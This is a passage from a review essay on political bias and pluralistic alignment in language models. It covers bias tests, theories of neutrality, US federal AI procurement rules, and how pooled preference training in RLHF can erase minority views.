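The scores run from 0 to 1, and a lower score means less bias. In October 2025, the worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. The two versions of GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than the earlier models. OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts, and moderate bias on charged ones.

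These scores measure the amount of bias, not its direction. A model that flattered liberals and conservatives equally might look centrist on a left-right scale, but its score on this test would be worse for both kinds of flattery. This is an advantage because models adapted strongly to the asker in Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment.

OpenAI's results are also relevant to the ceiling effect. Charged liberal prompts pulled its models away from objectivity more than charged conservative ones did, the reverse of the asymmetry in the questionnaires. In OpenAI's test, a model's usual answer is a balanced text, so it can shift in either direction. If models adapted more readily to conservatives, the conservative prompts should have had the larger effect here too. The comparison is loose, because using angry language is different from stating a party affiliation, but it is another reason to doubt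 that the eightfold ratio reflects a general feature of the models.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That total includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The test excluded web search, so the estimate doesn't cover slant from the choice of sources, which may matter a good deal for questions about elections. The grader is also an OpenAI model, so it may miss a slant that it shares with the models it grades.

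Anthropic says it trains Claude to "treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). It tests this even-handedness with paired prompts, which make the same request from opposite political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay in favour of stricter voter identification laws, and the other for an essay against them. If Claude writes a forceful essay for one side and a short, heavily qualified one for the other, it has treated the two unequally, even if each essay looks acceptable on its own.

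The Swedish study has most of what an outside test of this kind would need. Claude wrote the requested text in 90.6% of cases when the prompt was in favour of a proposal and in 98.9% when it was against. But some of the proposals are left-wing and others right-wing, so we can't tell from this gap which side Claude helps more. Bruinsma and colleagues could find out by sorting the proposals by political direction and comparing the results again.

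Paired prompts can't reveal every kind of lean, because each prompt assigns the model a side. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still recommend a Democrat in every race when someone asks it to choose.

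## What should a model do when people disagree?

Anyone who says that a model leans too far left, or that its advice is too individualist for Nigeria, has a view of how it should answer. When people disagree about a question, a model could give every user the same neutral reply, lay out the range of views, argue from whichever view the user picks, or give each answer as often as people do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined the last three options and named them Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism.

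### One question, four goals

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the three kinds of pluralism by asking whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In their made-up figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change. The table adds a single neutral default.

| Goal | What the model does | What a test checks |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral default | Gives everyone the same summary of costs and benefits, with no recommendation | Whether the reply stays the same whoever asks |
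| Overton pluralism | Presents all three positions and the reasons for them | Whether it covers the views people hold |
| Steerable pluralism | Argues from a priority the user names, such as access for people with limited mobility | Whether the answer follows from that priority |
| Distributional pluralism | Backs broad expansion in 50% of its replies, exemptions in 30% and no change in 20% | Whether the shares match |

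A single default is easy to explain and check. The model doesn't have to guess who is asking, and neighbours who ask the same question get the same answer. Sometimes there has to be one answer, as when software draws the city's new traffic plan. But somebody has to choose the default. Sorensen and colleagues point out that standard preference training aims at an average preference and treats disagreement as noise. A developer might settle on exemptions here because they sound moderate, but only 30% of residents rank them first.

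Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of policy ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers and no others. This suits requests for advice, because users see options they hadn't considered and can make up their own minds.

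The answers get long, though, and a list can make a fringe view look as well supported as a common one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has. The way the model divides up the views also affects how much support each side appears to have. If it gives each position one paragraph and treats exemptions for deliveries and exemptions for disabled drivers as separate positions, expansion gets three paragraphs out of four instead of two out of three, although nobody's opinion has changed.

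Steerable pluralism is useful to people who know which perspective they want, such as a campaigner drafting a speech. It differs from sycophancy because the user has asked for the perspective. Developers still have to decide which perspectives to allow, since few would want a model to adopt any hateful ideology a user requests. Broad labels such as "a Muslim view" also encourage stereotypes.

A model that reflects a user's values may make those values harder to change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) presents a mathematical model of people whose assistants keep a running estimate of their values. At each step, the estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's current values, while the assistant pulls those values a fraction α of the way back towards the estimate.

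Suppose someone's position on an issue has moved from 0 to 1, but the assistant's estimate is still 0. The estimate moves toward the person's position at rate λ, and the assistant pulls the person toward its estimate at rate α. If λ is 0.1, α is 0.2 and nothing else influences the person, the two converge at λ/(λ + α), or one third, so the person moves two thirds of the way back. If the assistant learns faster (λ = 0.4), they converge at two thirds. The pull is an assumption, not a finding about real users, but it is a reason for assistants to keep updating their picture of a user.

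Distributional pluralism is most useful for simulating a population, for example to test a survey before paying for interviews. It works less well for advice, because a resident who asks once gets one of the three positions at random. It also needs a target population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask whose views a general product like ChatGPT should match. For many open-ended questions, nobody has data on how common each answer is.

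A system can combine these goals, for instance by presenting the range of views by default and arguing for one of them when the user asks.

### How a good score can hide a bad answer

For Overton pluralism, Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring both coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model presents, and validity is the share of the views it presents that people hold. Suppose people in the city hold three views, and the model presents two of them, broad expansion and no change, along with a ban on all private cars, which nobody wants. It scores two thirds on both measures. If only coverage were measured, a model could raise its score by listing every position it could invent.

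A steerable model's answers should move towards the views of the people, or the principle, that the user named, and a large change in the answers doesn't prove that they have. Suppose 20% of residents with limited mobility want broad expansion, 60% want exemptions and 20% want no change, while the model's default answers split 50%, 30% and 20% in the same order. The total variation distance between the two, which is the share of answers that would have to change for them to match, is 0.3. When the model is asked to answer as a resident with limited mobility, it chooses no change 90% of the time and exemptions the other 10%. The prompt has changed the model's answers substantially, but their distance from the real group's answers has risen to 0.7.

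A model can match a population's overall distribution of views perfectly and still be wrong about every group in it, as in Wu and Bodhwani's example of a model that reverses the views of two equal groups. If 80% of residents without a car support expansion and 20% of car owners do, such a model's total variation distance from the city is zero, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. A council that used it to predict where protests would start would look in the wrong neighbourhoods.

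The distance can also be small when the model leaves out a view entirely. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% across three answers and the model's answers split 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose.

Researchers have tested some goals far more than others. Wu and Bodhwani searched for work available by 14 October 2026 and found 29 works that paired one of the three kinds of pluralism with a defined group of people. Some works covered several pairings, so there are 38 entries in all.

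| Goal | Whole population | Countries and regions | Subgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

In this collection, nobody had tested whether a model presents the range of views that people of a particular country, age or faith consider reasonable. This gap is serious because a list of views on marriage that seems complete in Stockholm may omit a common position in Lahore. The empty cell for steerable pluralism matters less, since a request to argue from a principle need not refer to any population. Wu and Bodhwani caution that the counts depend on their search and coding rules, so the counts may miss relevant work.

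### Disputed facts and unpopular rights

The argument over car-free streets is partly about facts. A city can measure whether closing a street reduces sales at its shops, but measurement can't settle whether quieter streets are worth the lost sales. A model can give everyone the same evidence about sales and present a range of views only on whether the change is worthwhile.

Deciding how a model should answer is harder when people dispute the evidence itself. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if it is conclusively verifiable or if the overwhelming majority of people agree with it, but they also call an answer reasonable if enough people agree with it. Taken literally, the second definition would make the claim that humans are not warming the climate reasonable wherever it is popular, even though the evidence shows that it is false.

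The definitions allow further restrictions, and on factual questions the evidence should take priority. Otherwise an Overton answer creates a false balance, and a distributional model gives some users a false answer, in proportion to how many people believe it. A steerable model can still explain how a climate sceptic reasons, as long as it doesn't present the sceptic's conclusion as established.

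Evidence can't settle disputes about rights in the same way. In Pourdavood's survey data, the country least accepting of homosexuality averaged 1.12 on a scale from 1 (strongest disapproval) to 10, so at least 88% of its respondents must have chosen 1. A model that matched this distribution would give that answer to nearly every gay teenager who asked. Refusing to discuss the subject could also do harm. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, warn that a refusal can keep members of a minority from learning their rights.

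Developers can set a minimum set of rights that no majority view can override. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, describes human safety and human rights as "paramount". This choice is defensible but not neutral, because it takes a moral position that some populations reject.

Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on those beliefs. Using this distinction, a model can accurately tell the teenager what the law says and that most people in the country disapprove, without adopting the majority's judgement in its advice.

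### When someone departs from local custom

A user may also disagree with the customs of the place they are in. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested whether models side with the custom or the person. The customs came from two existing datasets, covering 75 and 149 countries, and GPT-4o wrote a plausible personal preference that conflicted with each one. At a dinner in India, for example, the custom might be to wait for the host, but a guest might prefer to start while the food is hot.

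The model had to choose between following the custom and allowing the personal option. The researchers varied whether the guest, the host or both favoured the personal option, as well as each person's country, age and gender.

The main test used five small open-weight models and GPT-5.4-mini. Llama allowed the personal preference most often, followed by GPT. Mistral almost always chose the custom, even when both people preferred to ignore it. Models set a custom aside more often for reasons of identity, health or safety than for habit or convenience. Country shifted their choices by 7.8%, age by 1% and gender by 0.7%. They allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings, and followed custom more often in much of Asia and the Middle East.

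That pattern could be a stereotype, or it could reflect real differences in how strict customs are. To compare the models with people, Borah and colleagues recruited 200 participants from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The participants made 4,098 judgements about 63 situations, saying what they would do and what would be socially appropriate. The country where the situation took place was also the strongest predictor of their choices, so a model isn't necessarily wrong to take it into account.

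Participants agreed with each other least about situations in their own country. Borah and colleagues link this to earlier research in which people saw more variety within their own group than in other groups. A model that treats a country's customs as fixed may therefore reflect a foreigner's view of them.

The models were also poor at recognising which situations divided people. The highest correlation between the variation in a model's answers and the variation in people's answers was 0.24, for GPT. Telling the models to answer as someone of the participant's country, age and gender did not reliably help. It reduced the average error in how often they allowed the preference from 0.278 to 0.217 for OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, but raised it from 0.092 to 0.128 for DeepSeek.

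The ranking of individual models is less certain. Llama and GPT allowed preferences most often in the main test, but on the questions that people also answered, both chose the custom more often than people did. Mistral, which allowed preferences least often in the main test, was one of the two models with the least overall tilt in either direction. The forced choice also ruled out compromises, such as asking the host whether everyone may start.

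In ordinary use, a model could explain the custom, say how strictly local people follow it, and then help the user do what they have decided. The low correlation suggests that models would often be wrong about how strictly people follow the custom.

### Can a model be neutral?

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete political neutrality is impossible. A moderate view is still a political view, and a refusal to take sides favours whichever side is already stronger. A model that won't discuss car-free streets arguably helps the people who want no change. Even a commitment to hearing all sides rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares.

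They add that nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, because the long-term effects of an answer are uncertain and a developer's true intentions are hard to establish. Neutrality is also technically difficult, because training data and human feedback carry biases, and a model that is balanced on average may still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

None of this makes all answers equally biased, and Fisher and colleagues don't claim that it does. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality is a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it:

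- In a single reply, a model can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present the reasonable views, or label its own slant.
- Across all its replies, a system can treat every user alike, match each user's politics, or disclose its overall slant.
- Across the market, people can have a choice of models with different leanings.

Each approach has a drawback. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model replies only that schools now get 30%, they may take that as an endorsement of the figure. A market with varied models may not help individual users much either. GPT and Grok gave opposite voting recommendations before the American midterms, but someone who used only one of them would have seen only one recommendation.

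*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes measuring neutrality by "maximum equal approval". Researchers show an answer to people on each side of a dispute and ask whether it fairly includes their perspective. Among answers that all sides approve of equally, the best is the one with the highest approval. Suppose 85% of people who want more car-free streets approve of one summary but only 55% of their opponents do, while 70% of each group approve of another. The second is more neutral by this standard. It also beats a summary that only 20% of each group approve of, so a model can't score well just by giving answers that both sides dislike equally.

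Stray argues that a model can change people's minds and still be neutral, because good arguments ought to persuade people. In an experiment he cites from early 2024, talking about politics with various models raised people's stated intention to vote for Joe Biden by up to two percentage points. He doesn't count that shift alone as evidence of bias. A model trained to leave opinions exactly as they were might have to hide relevant facts.

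This method is a good reply to the claim that neutrality is too vague to pursue, because it lets researchers compare two answers without finding a perfectly neutral one. But someone still has to judge what the sides are and whom to survey. Approval can also conflict with accuracy. If one side rejects a well-established fact, an answer that omits it may win more equal approval than one that includes it. Stray offers the method as a default for cases where more specific knowledge is lacking, so it shouldn't apply to well-established facts that one side disputes.

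### Who decides?

For most users, the developer decides how a model responds when people disagree. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority on how the model should behave. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced, accurate information on political questions, and to be as reserved about its own opinions on subjects like abortion as most professionals are with the public. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document.

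OpenAI's approach is similar. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version of the company's rules, lists "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum" among the rule headings. Both are user-level rules, so a user can override them, for example by asking for a one-sided essay. Another rule forbids helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. Both companies therefore combine a balanced default with some steerability, and neither tries to match the proportions of opinions in a population in ordinary conversation.

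Developers have also consulted the public. Collective Constitutional AI (2024), a project by researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere, used input from about 1,000 Americans to write a constitution and train a model on it. OpenAI ran pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. The company said the results shaped some of its changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

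Consultation gives rules more legitimacy than a company's staff can alone, but it doesn't remove disagreement. Wu and Bodhwani warn against assuming that a collective constitution preserves the full range of views. Participants can easily agree that a model should be honest, but on abortion, a rule that most of them accept may be too vague to guide an answer, and a more specific one may impose the majority's view. A thousand Americans also can't represent users in India or Brazil.

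Governments can influence the rules through what they buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed in July, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires accuracy and openness about uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

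Vendors can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing their instructions to the model, specifications or test results. Such disclosure is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. The word "intentionally" narrows the rule considerably, because a political lean that a model picked up from its training text might not break the rule.

The order also illustrates the argument that neutrality is impossible. Some of its complaints are about accuracy, such as an image model that changed the race of popes and Vikings. But it also calls diversity, equity and inclusion a destructive ideology, and lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concepts. Americans disagree about how far those concepts describe reality, so a rule that treats them as dogma is not neutral.

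In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the order. New contracts must include the two principles, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procedures. Vendors must supply basic documents and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired political prompts, but OMB sets no minimum score. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

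Agencies have since moved in different directions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, at first toughened its draft contract clause. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the March 2026 draft called for contractors to make commercial efforts to comply with the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure compliance.

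The final clause, in force since 19 October, is milder. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on ideological judgements. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government can run its own tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. The clause is a temporary departure from GSA's usual regulations, and formal rulemaking is still to come.

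The Pentagon has kept the original language. In a memo dated 20 October, it told its buyers that compliance with the White House directives is mandatory and gave them contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). A company selling the same model to both could therefore face a ban on ideological judgements in one contract and only a duty to make reasonable efforts to be accurate in the other.

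## What is lost when many people's preferences are trained into one model?

The usual training method pools preference data from raters with different opinions and fits one reward model to all of it. This discards much of the information about who disagreed and how strongly. The language model is then trained toward a single set of scores, even if the developer wants it to present several views.

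### How a split vote becomes one answer

Suppose a user writes that they are struggling with a loss, and 60 of 100 raters prefer a secular reply while 40 prefer one that appeals to the user's faith. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this split if the secular reply's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two rewards. But the gap would also be 0.41 if all 100 raters were torn and each picked the secular reply six times out of ten, so the rewards can't separate disagreement from noise. Always giving the secular reply would overrule 40 people if they firmly want the religious one, but would bother hardly anyone if everyone was torn.

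Standard methods often discard even this much, because they record only the majority's choice for each pair and train the reward model as if everyone had agreed. The penalty then keeps falling as the gap widens, so nothing keeps the gap at 0.41.

The next stage of training can exaggerate the majority further. In theory, when developers train a language model towards high rewards with a brake that keeps it close to its starting point, the result is:

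new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here β is the strength of the brake. If the two replies were equally likely at the start and β is 1, the model gives the secular reply 60% of the time, as the raters would. If β is 0.1, the odds of the secular reply are raised to the tenth power, from 1.5:1 to about 58:1, and users get it 98% of the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes this loss of minority views as preference collapse.

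### Pooled training as an election

With three or more answers, pooling can also change which one wins. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives candidates points based on their place in each voter's ranking. With three candidates, each voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0.

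Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the 60% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Points from the 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

B wins, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

This happens because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates against the others must add up to the same total, called its Borda points, as its actual win rates. A beats B and C 60% of the time each, for a total of 1.2. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C every time, for a total of 1.4. Matching these totals gives rewards of about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. The fitted reward model therefore predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, but 60% actually do.

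B is arguably the better choice, since nobody ranks it last and 40% of people rank A last. But the outcome depends on C, which nobody ranks first, and that is harder to defend. Without C, A beats B by 60 to 40. Whoever chooses the candidate answers can therefore change the winner without changing anyone's opinion. Raters can also gain by lying, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% pretended to rank B last, B's average would fall to 0.8 and A would win with 1.2.

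The proof assumes unlimited data, an equal chance of comparing any two answers, a reward function that can give each answer any score, and a small penalty on large scores. Real training doesn't meet these conditions, because raters see only a few answers to each prompt and what a neural network learns from one prompt also affects its scores on others. The theorem describes the target of pooled training, and a particular reward model may rank some answers differently.

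Comparisons also leave out how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant for university applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of convenience from this information and 20% gain 50 points. The average user gains 9.2 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor omitting the information, so the assistant learns to omit it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

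### Learning a range of rewards

One remedy is to have the reward model output a distribution of scores for each answer, so that a divisive answer gets a wide spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about avoiding harm, without telling the reward model which were which. The answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. The drop showed that something missing from the data was affecting the choices.

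They then judged each answer by the low end of its distribution. On prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful reply, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25.1% of the time, and the most cautious version did so 13.4% of the time. The cautious version's accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. This caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but on contested questions it would favour bland answers that nobody strongly dislikes.

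The spread is also hard to learn. Fang and colleagues show that doubling every average score and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine either. To fix this, they add two rough labels for each answer, which record whether it scores above a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of scoring above the low one and a 50% chance of scoring above the high one. If its scores follow a bell curve, their average and standard deviation are both 1.

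With these labels, Fang and colleagues outperformed existing methods on four datasets with split votes. But the labels came from other reward models and from model judges, so the estimated spread may partly reflect how those models score answers rather than how much people disagree.

A bell curve also has a single peak, which suits small differences around a shared view better than two opposing camps. If half the raters love an answer and half hate it, a bell curve would put the most likely opinion in the middle, where there may be no raters. *Diffusion Reward Models*, a 2026 paper on more flexible distributions, found that raters often do form clusters or opposing camps, and that the learned distributions had several peaks more often where people disagreed more.

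Halpern and colleagues instead train several reward functions and weight them. The aim is for the weighted share of functions that prefer one answer to another to match the share of people who do, for every pair of answers. Five equally weighted functions could reproduce the split over the grieving user if three favoured the secular reply and two the religious one. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of functions can come close to matching people's choices, although finding a perfect match is computationally intractable in general.

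In their experiments, the sets matched people's choices better than the best possible single reward function. This is an easy test to pass, because they treat a single function as predicting that everyone prefers the higher-scoring answer, which is wrong whenever people disagree.

The method doesn't need to know which group each rater belongs to, but it can't discover the groups either. In one population, half the people might rank three answers A, B, C and half C, B, A. In another, half might rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pairwise vote is 50–50 in both populations, yet B is the natural compromise in the first and A in the second. The approach also takes a lot of compute, because the developer must train a separate language model for each reward function. The developer must then decide whether to show users all the answers, let them choose a model or pick one at random.

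### Protecting the worst-off group

A developer who needs a single model can try to make it acceptable to the group it serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best predicts their choices. It then retrains each reward model on the choices of its assigned raters, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. At each step of training the language model, it updates the model to increase the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest.

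Their experiments show why a minority might need this protection. When two groups with different tastes were the same size, a single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70.4% accuracy. When that group was outnumbered ten to one, accuracy fell to 42%, worse than guessing. Accuracy for the larger group rose from 66.8% to 71.6%.

The next table shows how often the trained models beat the starting model in three tests, each with its own pair of groups. The second figure in each cell is for the group that became the minority.

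| Test | MaxMin | One reward, equal groups | One reward, 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| 2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| 3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues mainly compare MaxMin with the models trained on unequal groups. But they describe an even mix of users for MaxMin, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. In that column, the second group gains only 2 to 8 points, on a test of 50 prompts. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, using tastes the researchers had assigned, and real people would be harder to sort into groups.

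The method can also require the majority to give up a lot. In the example with three answers, it would select B, because each group then gets at least 1 point. It would still select B if 99% of people ranked A first, so they would all get their second choice to keep the other 1% from getting their last.

Deciding which group is worst off is a less obvious problem. Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero, so a developer could add 10 to all of one group's scores, and that group would no longer appear worst off, even though no predicted choice had changed. The developer first has to put the groups on a common scale, and the choice of scale can determine which group the method protects. In one experiment in *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), the larger group had the lower average reward, so protecting the worst-off group would have meant protecting the majority.

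That paper's own method has the groups' reward models share a learned layer, so that a small group benefits from a large group's data. When the minority made up 1% of the data, its win rate was 34%, compared with 33% for MaxMin. This is a very small gain, though the majority did at least as well as before.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, skip the separate reward models and give more weight during training to groups whose choices the model predicts badly. This improved results for the worst-served groups on opinion data from different countries. The method requires a group label for every comparison. The researchers acknowledge that focusing on the worst-served groups can lower average performance, and they also explore a compromise between helping those groups and keeping the average high.

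Another risk is that training could focus mostly on a group whose average penalty it can't reduce. A group can be hard to predict when its own members disagree. If they split evenly on every pair, the penalty can't fall below 0.69, however much weight the group gets.

### What raters can choose from

These methods need data that show how individual people's choices differ. PRISM, one of the most widely used datasets of this kind, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the dataset works, then uses it to test personalised models. Participants first wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI system to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and gave 68,371 ratings on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The sample is diverse but leans towards White, Western and English-speaking people.

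Recruiting varied raters isn't enough if the answers they compare are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the example of the grieving user, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each everyday request, participants chose between answers that the researchers had selected to express different values. The team then had 21 models answer the same requests.

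Preferences varied widely within each country, while the models' English answers were almost all secular and favoured self-expression. Zhang and colleagues report that the models matched the preferences of only 41% of people. A person counted as matched only if their average choice was at least as secular and as favourable to self-expression as the lowest model scores. People's averages clustered around the middle, so many of the other 59% may prefer a balanced answer to a traditional one.

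Developers usually generate the candidate answers independently of each other. On average, only 15% of sets of four contained an answer with traditional values, and 30% contained one that emphasised economic and physical security. Generating answers with more randomness did not reliably raise these shares. People may therefore be unable to vote for the religious reply because it was never generated, whereas in the Borda example the result changed because C was included.

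Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely. In practice, they ask a model for four responses at once "that represent diverse values". The shares rose from 15% to 60% and from 30% to 53%.

They then tested whether models could learn a particular set of values from each kind of data. Further training on the ordinary candidates barely helped, with the trained models beating the originals about half the time. Models trained on the new candidates won about 70% to 90% of the time. A single model prompted in this way produced more useful data than 21 models sampled independently. Because a model judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, the experiment shows what models could learn from a perfectly consistent rater, and real raters are less consistent.

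The team used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how their judgments split. The dataset is much larger than PRISM, which has 27,172 comparisons counted the same way, but it covers far fewer countries.

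Even with good data, a reward model may not learn the contested cases. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained small reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset and compared how well the models predicted a choice when it was in their training data and when it wasn't. The models mostly memorised easy pairs, where people strongly preferred one answer, rather than close ones. With PRISM, the reward models also relied on clues to which of the 21 models had written an answer.

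In Community Alignment, all the candidates in a set come from one model, which removes that shortcut. But the reward models were much worse at predicting the choices of unfamiliar raters with less education. Zhang and colleagues had recruited most of these raters in a second wave to make the dataset more representative. Adding them did not ensure that a reward model would learn what people like them prefer.

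### Training on one group's ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied how much it matters whose ratings a developer uses. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities, for a total of 27,375 ratings. People gave the same answer different ratings in about 85% of cases.

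Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, conservatives gave ratings about 27% higher than liberals, and Black participants gave ratings 44% higher than White participants. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they are best read as differences in odds, not points on the rating scale. People within each group also disagreed, with agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

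Ali and colleagues then trained seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035. These differences are small, and the study reports them as about 3 to 5 percentage points.

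These results don't show that some groups are better teachers of emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models, and in the original ratings Black and White participants applied the term "emotional awareness" differently. GPT-4o-mini's standard may be closer to that of the White participants. Human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time, but that doesn't establish which group's standard the experts share. A fairer test would have people from both groups rate both sets of models.

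The method of combining conflicting ratings made a larger difference. The table shows how much each method reduced toxicity compared with no further training.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that including more perspectives can make models safer. The results support this, but they are weaker evidence for representing separate viewpoints, because averaging worked almost as well even though, like majority voting, it reduces each answer to a single rating. Majority voting seems to lose how strongly the minority objected. The amount of data matters too, since few answers had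 unanimous ratings.

Less detailed ratings had a similar effect. When the researchers reduced the five-point scale to a choice between "agree" and "disagree", the improvement shrank from 0.242 to 0.198.

### What the reward model starts with

A reward model's scores also reflect the language model it started from. Llama-based reward models prefer "freedom" and Gemma-based ones prefer "love", and Christian and colleagues traced these preferences back to Llama and Gemma themselves. They used the training equation to derive a reward that would turn any one language model into another. This reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give an answer.

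They calculated the reward that would make a small Gemma model answer like a small Llama model when asked to name the greatest thing ever in one word. They weighted it to ignore words that neither model was likely to use. "Freedom" scored highest, and "Love" scored lowest except for a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the gap generally grew with model size.

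Reward models become more alike when they are trained on more preference data, but two from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. The difference may have lasted because that team used a method that preserves more of the original language model.

This is a particular problem for methods that give each group its own reward model. The whole PRISM dataset has far fewer than the roughly 100,000 comparisons Christian and colleagues needed to shrink the gap substantially, and a group that makes up 1% of a dataset of 10,000 comparisons contributes only 100. With so little data, a minority group's reward model could reflect Llama or Gemma more than the people it is meant to represent. Developers could check by training the group's reward model once from Llama and once from Gemma, then seeing whether the two versions rank the same answers differently.

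## Why is taste harder to learn than length or format?

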